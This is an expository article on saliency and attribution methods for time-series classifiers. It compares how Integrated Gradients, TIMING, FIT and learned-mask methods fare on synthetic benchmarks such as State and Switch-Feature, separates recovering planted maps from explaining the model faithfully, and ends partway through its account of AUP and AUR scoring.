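# Recovering planted saliency maps versus explaining the model faithfully in synthetic time-series benchmarks

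## Saliency maps, the methods that make them, and two ways to test them

Attribution methods score each input of a trained model by its importance to a prediction. Researchers often test these methods on synthetic time series with planted important inputs. In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) compared several methods on one such dataset, Switch-Feature. ContraLSP and Extrmask recovered the planted inputs best, but they scored lower than the older Integrated Gradients and its variant TIMING on a measure of how far the inputs a method picks move the model's output.

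A multivariate time series is a table with one row per time step and one column per feature. Each cell holds the value of one feature at one time step. An intensive-care record might have 48 hourly rows and about 30 columns of vital signs and laboratory values; a series in Switch-Feature has 100 rows and three columns. The model in these studies is usually a small recurrent network, which reads the rows in order, keeps a memory of earlier ones, and outputs a probability for each class, such as whether the patient dies or survives. A saliency map, or attribution, scores how important each cell of an input is to the model's prediction on that input. For a classifier $F$ and a series $x$ with $T$ steps and $D$ features, the map is another $T \times D$ table whose entry at $(t,d)$ scores the cell $x_{t,d}$. The map normally explains the probability of the class that the model ranks first, written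 $F_{\hat y}(x)$.

Some methods attach a sign to the score. If a model puts a patient's risk of death at 0.8, a signed attribution might give a high lactate reading +0.3 and a healthy blood pressure −0.1, because the first raised the prediction and the second lowered it. An unsigned attribution gives only the strength of each effect. Integrated Gradients, GradSHAP, DeepLIFT, LIME and TIMING produce signed maps. Most methods designed specifically for time series produce unsigned ones, which Jang and colleagues criticize because people reading an explanation usually want to know which inputs raised the prediction. Taking absolute values turns a signed map into an unsigned one, but the signs can't then be recovered.

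### Recovery and faithfulness

The maker of a synthetic dataset writes a label rule, a formula that produces each label from a few chosen cells, and the planted map marks those cells. Recovery is how closely a method's saliency map matches the planted map. Faithfulness is how well the saliency map reflects what the trained model's output depends on. A map can score well on one and poorly on the other, because the model was trained only on examples of the rule's output and may depend on different cells.

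Suppose a label depends on heart rate alone, but blood pressure rises and falls with heart rate in the training data. A network can then predict the label quite well from blood pressure. A faithful map of that network would mark blood pressure and fail the recovery test, while a map that marked heart rate would pass despite describing the network wrongly. Jang and colleagues write that synthetic data carry "no guarantee that the model correctly focuses on the important points". Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues had already noted in *What Went Wrong and When?* (2020), which introduced Switch-Feature and the simpler State dataset, that any test against planted truth depends on the reliability of the model. To limit the problem, they added a third, deliberately easy dataset, in which the label turns to 1 at the first spike in one particular feature, and trained a network on it to a near-perfect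 AUC of 0.99. That helps, but high accuracy only shows that the network's outputs agree with the label rule on this kind of data, and the network could still be using different cells from those in the rule.

Image researchers encountered a version of this problem earlier. A saliency map of a photograph can be graded by drawing a box around the object and measuring how much of the attribution falls inside. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a picture of a cabbage butterfly for which the paper's method also marked pixels on the leaf. The box test counts those pixels as errors, even though marking them would be correct if the network had learned that such butterflies sit on leaves.

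A white-box test avoids this problem because the experimenter skips the training and explains a hand-written function, whose dependence on its inputs is known. In *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) used series with 50 steps and 50 features and picked a small set of salient times or salient features at random. They then wrote a function that is zero except at the salient times, where it adds up the squared readings $x_{t,i}^2$ of the salient features $i$.

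In a white-box test, the model being explained is the hand-written label rule itself, so recovery and faithfulness pick out the same cells. In a black-box test, the experimenter trains a network on data with a planted map and then explains that network, without a known rule for how it depends on its inputs. Crabbé and van der Schaar did this with State and a recurrent network of 200 hidden units, and warned that the result depends on the network as well as on the saliency method. All Switch-Feature results come from black-box tests. FIT and DeepLIFT cannot run on the hand-written function, so the only evidence about them also comes from black-box tests.

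Tests of faithfulness on a black-box model change the input and measure how the output responds. CPD, the score on which Integrated Gradients and TIMING do best, removes the highest-scored cells one at a time and adds up the changes in the model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that deleting inputs can create something unlike anything in the training data, and that the output may change for that reason alone. They reported that no empirical test they could think of separated artefacts of the disturbance from faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. They instead listed properties that any sensible attribution should have and derived a method from them.

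### Integrated Gradients and its relatives

The gradient of the output with respect to a cell measures how fast the output changes when the cell changes slightly. Its well-known defect as a measure of importance is that it can be zero for an input that affected the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives $x$ no importance, although the output rose only because $x$ moved from 0 to 2.

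Integrated Gradients repairs this by collecting gradients along a whole path. It needs a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moves in a straight line from there to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x) = (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_{\hat y}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\, d\alpha .$$

The model's input is the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the real series at $\alpha = 1$. The integral is the average sensitivity of the output to the cell along this path, and the factor in front is the difference between the cell's real and baseline values. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is one half, the difference is 2, and $x$ gets a score of 1. In practice, the computation takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

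That score of 1 is exactly the rise in the output, and this holds in general. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness:

$$\sum_{t,d} \mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x) = F_{\hat y}(x) - F_{\hat y}(x').$$

The scores add up exactly to the difference between the prediction on the real input and the prediction on the baseline. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this property, called completeness, gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. A score of −0.1 means that the cell lowered the predicted probability by 0.1 relative to the baseline.

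With time series the usual baseline is zero in every cell, and the formula shortens to $x_{t,d}$ times the average gradient along $\alpha x$, the path that scales the whole series up from zero. A cell whose reading is exactly zero therefore always scores zero, however the model uses it. This can affect recovery on Crabbé and van der Schaar's hand-written function, where the integral gives each salient cell a score of $x_{t,i}^2$, exactly what the cell added to the sum. If the reading is close to zero, so is the score, but the planted map still marks the cell with a 1. Recovery and faithfulness agree on which cells matter in this function but differ on what those cells should score.

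Even knowing the function does not fully determine the saliency map. Sundararajan and colleagues take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, because $x_1$ is always the smaller along the straight path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, which gives each input half the credit. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which seems right, because an input's contribution depends partly on which comparison one has in mind.

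*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value. GradSHAP uses gradients to estimate SHAP values. Captum, a software library of attribution methods, implements GradSHAP by adding noise to the input, drawing a baseline at random, picking a random point between the two, and multiplying the gradient there by the difference between input and baseline. It repeats these steps and averages the results.

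*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which also compares the input with a reference but propagates the difference back through the network layer by layer, in a single pass. The contributions again add up to the change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can produce different maps for two networks that compute the same function, which cannot happen with Integrated Gradients.

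TIMING starts from two complaints about the zero baseline. When every cell shrinks in step, the relations between earlier and later readings stay intact, so the calculation never shows what the model does when a temporal pattern breaks. And a series scaled down to, say, a fifth of its size may look like nothing the network met in training, in which case the gradients there are of doubtful value. Jang and colleagues' remedy is to hold part of the series at its real values while the rest travels up from zero. Let $M$ be a table of zeros and ones, with 1 for the cells that travel and 0 for those that stay put. Their building block, MaskingIG, is

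$$\mathrm{MaskingIG}_{t,d}(x, M) = x_{t,d}\, M_{t,d} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_{\hat y}\big(\alpha (M \odot x) + (1-M) \odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies tables cell by cell. Drawing $M$ at random, one cell at a time, and averaging gives a variant they call RandIG. TIMING draws whole segments instead, each a run of consecutive steps of one feature, on the grounds that isolated surviving cells do not preserve any recognisable stretch of the signal. The score of a cell is the average of MaskingIG over those draws in which the cell travelled.

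Computing a full integral for every draw would be slow. Jang and colleagues prove that the order of averaging and integration can be switched, so their implementation follows the path only once and draws a new set of segments at each step. It restores those segments to their real values, computes the gradient, and ignores the gradient at the restored cells. Finally, it divides each cell's total by the number of steps at which that cell was not restored. The default for the intensive-care data is 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours each.

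TIMING's scores are not complete. Each run of MaskingIG is complete with respect to its own starting point, the series with only the travelling cells set to zero. But TIMING averages each cell over a different set of runs, with different starting points, so its scores do not add up to a single change in output. For example, take $F = x_1 x_2$ at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. Ordinary Integrated Gradients gives each cell 0.5, for a total of 1. If $x_1$ travels alone while $x_2$ stays at its real value, $x_1$ gets the full 1, and the reverse holds for $x_2$. Suppose the three possible draws (first cell travels, second travels, both travel) are equally likely. Each cell then scores 0.75, the average of 1 and 0.5 over the two draws in which it travels, and the scores sum to 1.5 although the output rose by only 1. TIMING's scores keep their signs, but they cannot be read as shares of a probability. This does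 not directly hurt TIMING under CPD, which uses only the order of the cells by absolute score.

### Occlusion, local models and FIT

Other methods don't use gradients. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, samples inputs near the one being explained and records the model's predictions on them. It then fits a simple linear model to those predictions and uses the coefficients as the scores.

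Feature occlusion (FO) replaces a cell with zero or a random number from a uniform distribution, and scores the cell by how much the prediction changes. Tonekaboni and colleagues noticed that these replacements can lie far outside the feature's actual range, and proposed augmented feature occlusion (AFO), which draws the replacement from the same feature's values elsewhere in the training data. Both methods change only one cell at a time, so a cell will look unimportant if neighboring cells carry the same information.

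FIT, the main proposal of the same paper, works with a model that issues a new prediction at every time step, and scores how much of the latest change in that prediction a reading accounts for. Write $X_{0:t}$ for everything observed up to time $t$, and $x_{S,t}$ for the reading (or set of readings) under examination. The score is

$$I(x_S, t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y|X_{0:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y|X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big),$$

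where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The first term is the whole shift in the prediction between $t-1$ and $t$. The second is the part of the shift still missing when the model learns only $x_{S,t}$ and none of the other new readings. If that one reading is enough to reproduce the new prediction, the second term vanishes and the score is as high as it can be.

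A network cannot process a row with missing values, so FIT trains a separate generative model to fill them in with plausible ones, given the past and the known reading. FIT then averages the network's predictions over many such fillings. A negative score means that the reading alone moves the network further from its final prediction than no new reading would. It does not mean that the reading lowers the prediction, so FIT counts as unsigned. FIT can give a reading a positive score only at steps where the prediction changes, because otherwise the first term is zero.

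### Learned masks

Dynamask, Extrmask and ContraLSP find their maps by optimising a mask, a table of numbers between 0 and 1 with one number for each cell of the input. A cell with mask value 1 keeps its real reading, a cell with value 0 has its reading replaced by a substitute, and values in between mix the two. The optimiser hides as much of the input as it can while preserving the model's prediction. The salient cells are those it cannot hide without changing that prediction. Fong and Vedaldi, who devised this scheme for images, called it a preservation game.

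The mask is fitted to the model's own prediction, without using the true label or the planted map. In that sense it is designed for faithfulness, as is Sundararajan and colleagues' Integrated Gradients. But the mask method looks for a small set of cells that is enough to preserve the prediction, rather than measuring what each cell contributes. Suppose a model raises an alarm whenever either of two readings is high, and both are high. A mask can keep one reading and discard the other without changing the prediction. Integrated Gradients gives the two readings equal scores, provided that they have equal values and the model treats them alike.

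Crabbé and van der Schaar's Dynamask fits a separate mask $M$ to each series by minimising three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_e(M) + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_a(M) + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_c(M).$$

The prediction error $\mathcal{L}_e$ compares the model's output on the partly hidden series with its output on the original, using squared error for regression and cross-entropy for classification. The choice of replacement for a hidden cell matters a good deal. Dynamask computes it from the same feature at neighbouring times, using a moving average around the cell, an average over past steps only, or a Gaussian blur that widens as the mask value falls. A sudden jump in blood pressure therefore counts as important if smoothing it away changes the prediction.

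The size penalty $\mathcal{L}_a$ sorts all mask values from lowest to highest and measures their squared distance from a target list of zeros followed by ones, in which a fraction $a$ of the entries are ones. With ten cells and $a = 0.3$, the target is seven zeros and three ones. A mask that matches this target once sorted has a penalty of 0, whereas a mask that spreads the same total evenly, with 0.3 in every cell, has a penalty of 2.1. The term therefore limits how many cells the mask can mark and pushes each value towards 0 or 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar wanted this because a map full of middling values is hard to read. They choose the smallest $a$ that keeps the prediction error below a set threshold.

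The last term, $\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{t,i} |m_{t+1,i} - m_{t,i}|$, penalises every change in a feature's mask value from one time step to the next, so it favours salient regions that are connected in time. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe it as a prior belief or a preference of the user. The term does not depend on the model being explained.

Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, objected to the fixed substitutions. Imagine a signal with a spike at regular intervals and one larger spike at the end, and suppose that only the large one matters. Blurring or averaging away one of the regular spikes breaks the rhythm, which may disturb the model, and the spike then looks important. A better substitution would be another ordinary spike, but no local average can supply one. Enguehard's method, Extrmask, therefore trains a second neural network alongside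 the mask to produce the substitutions. The model receives

$$\Phi(x, m) = m \times x + (1 - m) \times \mathrm{NN}(x),$$

and the optimiser adjusts both the mask and the network so as to minimise

$$\lambda_1 \|m\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\mathrm{NN}(x)\|_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(\Phi(x,m))\big).$$

The first term keeps the mask small and the third keeps the prediction close to the original. Without the second, the network could copy the input and the mask could drop to zero everywhere, which would preserve the prediction without marking any cell. The second term penalises the size of the substitutions, so they depart from zero, which Enguehard takes to be the uninformative value, only where that helps to preserve the prediction. (Zero has a special role in Integrated Gradients too.) Enguehard dropped Dynamask's sorted-list penalty because nobody knows the right $a$ in advance for complicated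 data, and searching for it means training many masks. Extrmask also omits the jump penalty. Enguehard notes that a method of this kind cannot distinguish a feature that raises the prediction from one that lowers it.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced ContraLSP in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*. They argued that replacing masked cells with zeros or averages can give the series a shape absent from the model's training data, while blurs and learned substitutions can stay so close to the original that they still carry information about the class. They wanted substitutions that look like real data but resemble series of a different kind, which they call counterfactuals.

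Their substitution network learns to make them through a contrastive loss. At each round the method sorts the current substitutions into two clusters by similarity. It then takes one of them, measures its average distance $D_{ap}$ to its nearest neighbours in its own cluster and its average distance $D_{an}$ to random members of the other, and adds

$$\max(0,\, D_{an} - D_{ap} - b) + \|x^r\|_1$$

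to the objective, where $x^r$ is the substitution and the margin $b$ is 1. The first part pulls the substitution towards the other cluster, and the second, much as in Extrmask, keeps it small. Liu and colleagues state the aim as making $D_{an}$ smaller than $D_{ap}$ by a margin. The printed formula is more lenient, since the first part is already zero whenever $D_{an}$ exceeds $D_{ap}$ by no more than 1. The clusters also come from the substitutions themselves and not from class labels, and Liu and colleagues concede that the resulting counterfactuals may not be strong enough.

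The mask changes as well. Each cell of each series has a gate with an adjustable setting $\mu'$, and during training the mask value is $\mu'$ plus random noise, cut off below 0 and above 1. Gates with settings well below 0 or well above 1 stay shut or open whatever the noise does, and the optimiser tends to end up with many of these. The size penalty is the expected number of gates that are not fully shut,

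$$\sum_{t,d} \left( \frac12 + \frac12 \,\mathrm{erf}\!\left( \frac{\mu'_{t,d}}{\sqrt2\, \delta} \right) \right),$$

with $\delta$ the spread of the noise and erf the Gaussian error function. Where Extrmask's penalty adds up the mask values, this one roughly counts cells, so turning a marked cell down from 1 to 0.6 saves very little and shutting it completely saves a lot. When training is over the noise goes, and the mask is the same every time.

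A trend function replaces Dynamask's jump penalty to keep the mask smooth over time. For each feature, a small network takes that feature's whole series as input and returns a number $\tau$ for every time step. The gate's setting is then $\mu' = \mu \cdot \sigma(\tau \mu)$, where $\mu$ is a free parameter for the cell and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The shape of the signal therefore controls how sharply each gate responds to its $\mu$. Neighbouring steps with similar trends tend to get similar mask values, but the mask can still change abruptly where the signal does.

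The full objective is the sum of the prediction error, the gate count weighted by $\alpha$, and the contrastive loss weighted by $\beta$. Liu and colleagues set these weights separately for each dataset, using $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$ on Switch-Feature, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ on State, and $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\beta = 0.01$ on the intensive-care records. They name the choice of sparsity settings as a limitation of the method. The limitation is more serious on real data, where there is no planted map to show whether a mask has marked too many or too few cells.

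## How the synthetic datasets are built

When a saliency method runs on real data, researchers don't know which inputs affect the outcome or which inputs the trained model uses. Crabbé and van der Schaar ordered their three experiments by how many of these unknowns remain. The first explains a hand-written function, so both are known. The second explains a network trained on synthetic data, so only the inputs the network uses are unknown. The third explains a network trained on hospital records, so both are unknown. Planted maps exist only in the first two settings, and State and Switch-Feature belong to the second.

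### Rare-Time and Rare-Observation

The datasets at the first level are little more than noise. For each of 50 features, Crabbé and van der Schaar generate 50 readings with the recursion

$$x_t = 0.25\,x_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_{t-2} + 0.05\,x_{t-3} + \epsilon_t ,$$

where $\epsilon_t$ is standard normal noise, so each reading depends only weakly on those before it. The hand-written function sums the squared readings in a block of salient cells. In the version that Liu and colleagues call Rare-Time, the block covers five consecutive steps at a random position and 25 fixed features. In Rare-Observation it covers five randomly chosen features during 25 fixed steps. Either way the block holds 125 of the 2,500 cells, or 5%.

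The planted map marks this block, and the function cannot depend on anything outside it. According to the *Datasets* documentation page for time_interpret, Enguehard's software library, the routine that builds the white box takes the true saliency map as one of its two arguments.

Liu and colleagues also made a harder version with 100 series in two groups of 50, each with its own block. The first group keeps the sum of squares, while the second uses the square of the sum. Suppose a step has two salient readings, 0.5 and −2. The sum of squares is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, and replacing either reading with zero lowers it. The square of the sum is (−1.5)² = 2.25, and replacing the 0.5 with zero raises it to 4. The 0.5 therefore lowers the output in the second group, but the planted map gives both cells a 1, and none of the planted maps in these benchmarks records a sign.

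These datasets test whether a method can find a few relevant cells among many irrelevant ones. They don't test whether it can trace an effect through time, because both functions compute the output at each step from the readings at that same step.

### State

The State dataset starts from a hidden Markov model. At every time step the process is in one of two states, which are not part of the data, and a transition matrix gives the probability of each state at the next step. The state sets the average values of the three features and selects the feature that decides the label. Tonekaboni and colleagues start the process in either state with equal probability. They draw each row of readings from a normal distribution whose averages are (0.1, 1.6, 0.5) in the first state and (−0.1, −0.4, −1.5) in the second. Every feature has a variance of 0.8 (a standard deviation of about 0.9). Within a state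 the features are practically independent. One pair has a correlation of about 0.01, and the papers disagree on which pair it is in the second state, but a correlation this small hardly matters.

The label rule takes one reading from the row and turns it into a probability with the logistic function:

$$P(y_t = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x_{t,k}}} .$$

Here $k$ is the second feature in the first state and the third feature in the second state. A coin toss with that probability then determines the label. The first feature never affects the label.

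Suppose the process is in the second state at step 17 and the three readings are 0.6, 0.3 and −1.2. In this state the rule uses only the third reading, so the label at step 17 is 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{1.2}) \approx 0.23$ and 0 otherwise. The planted map marks the third feature at step 17. If the process had been in the first state with the same readings, the rule would have used the second reading, 0.3, the probability would have been 0.57, and the map would have marked the second feature.

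Every step gets its own label in this way, so a series of 200 steps has 200 labels.

### Switch-Feature

Switch-Feature uses the same kind of label rule with three states. The first state selects the first feature, the second state the second, and the third state the third, so every feature drives the label some of the time. Each state is equally likely at the start. At every later step, the process has a 95% chance of staying in its current state, so a visit lasts 20 steps on average and a series of 100 steps contains about five changes. From the first or second state, the process has a 3% chance of moving to the third and a 2% chance of moving to the remaining one. From the third, it has a 3% chance of moving to the first and a 2% chance of moving to the second.

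The readings come from Gaussian processes, which generate a whole curve at once so that nearby points have similar values. The averages are (0.8, −0.5, −0.2) in the first state, (0, −1, 0) in the second and (−0.2, −0.2, 0.8) in the third. The variance is 0.1, much smaller than in State. The correlation between two time points falls with the square of their distance, at a rate the papers give as $\gamma = 0.2$. If distance is measured in steps, the correlation is 0.82 between readings one step apart and 0.04 between readings four steps apart. The curves are therefore fairly smooth but jump to a new level when the state changes.

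The following made-up stretch of a series shows one such change. The reading that the label rule uses at each step is in bold.

| Step | State | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Probability of label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | first | **0.9** | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.71 |
| 42 | first | **0.7** | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.67 |
| 43 | second | 0.1 | **−1.1** | 0.0 | 0.25 |
| 44 | second | −0.1 | **−0.9** | 0.1 | 0.29 |

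At step 42 the rule uses the first feature, whose reading of 0.7 gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.7}) = 0.67$. The process then moves to the second state, a transition that had a 2% probability. There the rule uses the second feature, whose reading of −1.1 gives a probability of 0.25.

### The network that the methods explain

Jang and colleagues generate 1,000 series for each dataset, train a network on 800 of them and use the other 200 to test the saliency methods. The network is a single-layer gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network whose learned gates control how much of its memory each new row overwrites. It receives the readings and the labels but not the states, so it must infer from the readings which feature currently matters.

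Other papers use the same design but train the network differently. On State, Crabbé and van der Schaar make 80 passes through the training data with a learning rate of 0.001, while Liu and colleagues make 50 passes with a learning rate of 0.0001. Their networks may therefore depend on the cells in different ways, even though the label rule and the planted map are the same. This makes score differences of a few hundredths between papers hard to interpret.

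The coin toss in the label rule also limits how accurate any network can be. Even a model given the hidden states and the exact label rule would predict the label correctly only about 80% of the time on State and about 70% on Switch-Feature. Tonekaboni and colleagues could cite a near-perfect score on their easy dataset as a sign that the network had learned the intended rule. No network can reach such a score on State or Switch-Feature, so a mediocre score there could come from the noise or from a network that has learned something else.

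### Which cells the planted map marks

In the version Jang and colleagues use, the planted map marks one cell at every time step. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and states and features are numbered from zero, the marked cells are $(t, s_t)$ for Switch-Feature and $(t, 1 + s_t)$ for State. The map therefore marks a third of the cells in each series, which is 100 of 300 for Switch-Feature and 200 of 600 for State.

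Tonekaboni and colleagues, who invented the datasets, instead marked a cell only when the state changes. In the stretch of Switch-Feature above, the every-step map marks all four bold cells, while the change-only map marks just the second feature at step 43. Over a whole Switch-Feature series, the change-only map marks about five cells, compared with 100 in the every-step map.

Each definition is reasonable. The change-only map shows which new reading accounts for a shift in the prediction, which is also what FIT is meant to measure. Tonekaboni and colleagues noted that gradient and attention methods often found the right feature in each state but kept marking it for as long as the state lasted, which they counted as a failure to find the important time. Crabbé and van der Schaar replied, in effect, that the label rule uses one feature at every step, so there is "exactly one salient feature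 at any given time", which would make it correct to mark the feature throughout the state.

The choice greatly affects the results. One common metric, AUROC, is the probability that a marked cell gets a higher score than an unmarked one, so random maps score 0.5. With the change-only map on State, FIT had an AUROC of 0.80 and Integrated Gradients 0.57. With the every-step map, Crabbé and van der Schaar found 0.93 for their own method, Dynamask, 0.91 for Integrated Gradients, and at most 0.85 for every other method, including FIT. They also trained a new network, so the definition of the map may not explain the whole reversal. But it explains much of it, because a method that marks the right feature at every step makes very few errors under the every-step definition and a great many under the change-only one.

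The every-step map seems better for testing recovery because it marks the cells that the label rule uses, whereas the change-only map omits most of them. But the label also depends on the hidden state, and the every-step map does not account for readings that help a network infer that state.

### An oddity in State's transition matrix

The papers print this transition matrix for State:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix} .$$

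Each row of the transition matrix gives the probabilities of the next state for one current state. The two rows are identical, so at every step after the first, the process has a 90% probability of being in the second state, regardless of its previous state. The readings at each step depend only on the state at that step, so they are independent of the readings at every other step. Their order would therefore carry no information, and a recurrent network's memory would not help.

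This is a strange property for a dataset meant to have complex temporal dynamics. It also conflicts with the main text of the 2020 paper, where Tonekaboni and colleagues write that they modelled the transition probabilities "as a function of time". The matrix in the paper's appendix has identical rows. Crabbé and van der Schaar, Liu and colleagues, and Jang and colleagues all reprint this matrix, and Liu and colleagues also repeat the description of time-dependent transitions.

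The results in the 2020 paper allow a rough check of the printed matrix, which implies that the state changes about 36 times in 200 steps. The change-only map would then mark 6% of the cells. Random scores give an AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) close to the share of marked cells, so about 0.06 here. Four methods were nearly random on State, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.54, but their AUPRC ranged from 0.023 to 0.031. That suggests roughly half as many changes as the matrix implies, or fewer.

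The same calculation fits Switch-Feature less well. About 1.7% of the cells should be marked, so a random map should have an AUPRC of about 0.017. Feature occlusion and GradSHAP, both close to random with an AUROC of 0.51, had AUPRCs of 0.031 and 0.036. Averaging AUPRC series by series could explain this, because a random map's expected AUPRC rises above the share of marked cells when a series has very few of them. For five marked cells out of 300, it is about 0.034. The same correction would raise the expected AUPRC for State to about 0.07 and make the mismatch there worse. So the State data of 2020 probably did not come from the printed matrix, although the check is indirect.

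It is harder to tell whether later papers used it to generate their data. The time_interpret documentation describes its version of State as the hidden Markov model from the Dynamask paper. It lists adjustable settings for the starting probabilities and the feature averages but none for the transition matrix, so answering the question would require checking the code. The descriptions are imprecise in other places too. Crabbé and van der Schaar give State a length of 200 steps but say in a footnote that none of their experiments uses more than 100. Tonekaboni and colleagues call the process behind Switch-Feature a two-state model but give probabilities for three states.

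If State does follow this matrix, the third feature drives the label at about 180 of the 200 steps. A map that marked the third feature at every step, regardless of the series or the network, would then have a precision and a recall of about 90%. High recovery on State would therefore be weak evidence that a method can follow changes in importance over time. Switch-Feature does not have this problem, since its printed matrix gives long visits to all three states. The conflict between recovery and CPD on Switch-Feature also does not depend on how State was made.

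### Spike

Spike, the deliberately easy dataset in the 2020 paper, also belongs to the second level. Each series has three features and 80 steps. The background comes from a nonlinear recursion in which each value depends on earlier values and their products, and two of the features also drift upwards. Each feature has a 50% chance of receiving spikes. For each feature that does, Tonekaboni and colleagues draw the number from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2 and put the spikes at random times. The label is 0 until the first spike in one chosen feature and 1 from then on.

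The planted map marks only the cell with that first spike, out of 240 cells. The Poisson draw can be zero, so about 57% of the series have no spike in the chosen feature and no marked cell.

Spike requires memory because a spike at step 20 still determines the label at step 60. In State and Switch-Feature, the label rule uses only the current state and the current reading. The Spike rule also involves no randomness, so a network can learn it almost perfectly.

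Even so, the planted map reflects a judgement that only the first spike in the chosen feature matters. Tonekaboni and colleagues report that FIT and the occlusion methods marked only that spike, while gradient methods marked every spike. If the feature has spikes at steps 20 and 50, the first alone explains why the label changes at step 20. At step 60, however, either spike would be enough to make the label 1, so removing the first would change nothing. Marking both spikes is therefore wrong as an explanation of when the label changed, but defensible as an explanation of the later predictions.

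### Planted patterns

Newer benchmarks plant whole patterns instead of single readings and usually give each series one label. In FreqShapes, the class depends on the shape of a repeated spike and the spacing between spikes. SeqComb plants rising and falling stretches, and the class depends on whether a series contains two rising stretches, two falling, one of each or none. In LowVar, the class depends on a stretch in which one feature varies unusually little. The map marks the cells that the pattern occupies, but these don't always reflect the full rule. In FreqShapes, it marks only the spikes, although the gaps between them also determine the class.

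Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, turned this kind of construction into a reusable Python package, because researchers had been writing a new generator for each study. Every series is a sum,

$$x = n + f ,$$

where $n$ is a background signal and $f$ is a pattern specific to the class, equal to zero outside a chosen window. The background can be random noise, a random walk, a trend or a seasonal wave, among others, and the pattern can be a peak, a trough or a pulse. The package records the window as the planted map when it creates the series. With several features, each can have its own background and pattern, and the user can choose whether the windows line up in time.

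Baer's worked example has two classes and series of 100 steps with one feature. The background in both classes is normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. A series in class 0 gets a smooth bump with a height of 3, and a series in class 1 gets a wave of the same height that repeats every 10 steps. The bump or wave occupies 30 steps at a random position. If it runs from step 41 to 70, the map has a 1 in those 30 cells and a 0 in the other 70. The example uses 200 series for training and 50 for testing.

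Here, the user fixes the class first, and the class determines which pattern goes into the series. In State and Switch-Feature, the generator instead draws the readings first, and one reading then sets the odds of the label. Because the labels here are not drawn at random, a network can reach high accuracy. If it does, and the pattern is the only thing that distinguishes the classes, the network is probably using the pattern. The noisier datasets cannot support this argument.

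Baer warns that this argument fails if the construction leaves some other difference between the classes, because a network can then learn that difference as a shortcut. This might easily happen in the worked example, which standardises the data. If that means subtracting each series' own average, the bump in class 0 raises the average, so the subtraction lowers the rest of the series. The wave in class 1 completes three full cycles in its window and leaves the average almost unchanged. The background would then sit lower in class 0 than in class 1, and a network could tell the classes apart using cells that the planted map marks as irrelevant.

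Even a network that uses the pattern may not need all of it. One cycle of the wave might be enough to identify class 1, and the bump is close to the background level at its edges. The planted map marks all 30 cells, so if the network relied on only ten of them, a saliency map that correctly marked those ten would miss two thirds of the window.

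## How a map is scored against the planted truth

A saliency map gives every cell a score, while a planted map only marks some cells, so the usual way to compare them is to pick a threshold and select the cells that score at or above it. Precision is the share of selected cells that the planted map marks, and recall is the share of marked cells that the threshold selects. Both depend on the threshold, so Crabbé and van der Schaar averaged each over all thresholds from 0 to 1. These averages, called AUP and AUR, became the standard measures of recovery on State and Switch-Feature.

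### AUP, AUR and the rescaling of maps

Write $A$ for the set of marked cells, $m_c$ for the score of cell $c$, and $\hat A(\tau)$ for the cells with a score of at least $\tau$. Then

$$P(\tau) = \frac{|A \cap \hat A(\tau)|}{|\hat A(\tau)|}, \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{|A \cap \hat A(\tau)|}{|A|},$$

$$\mathrm{AUP} = \int_0^1 P(\tau)\, d\tau, \qquad \mathrm{AUR} = \int_0^1 R(\tau)\, d\tau .$$

The names are short for the area under the precision curve and the area under the recall curve. Higher is better for both.

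These integrals need scores between 0 and 1. Learned masks have them already, but an Integrated Gradients score can be any number, positive or negative. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore rescale the maps of other methods by subtracting the smallest score and dividing so that the largest becomes 1:

$$m_c = \frac{r_c - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}} .$$

(Their printed formula divides by $r_{\max}$ alone, which gives a top score of 1 only if the smallest score is 0. This is presumably a slip.)

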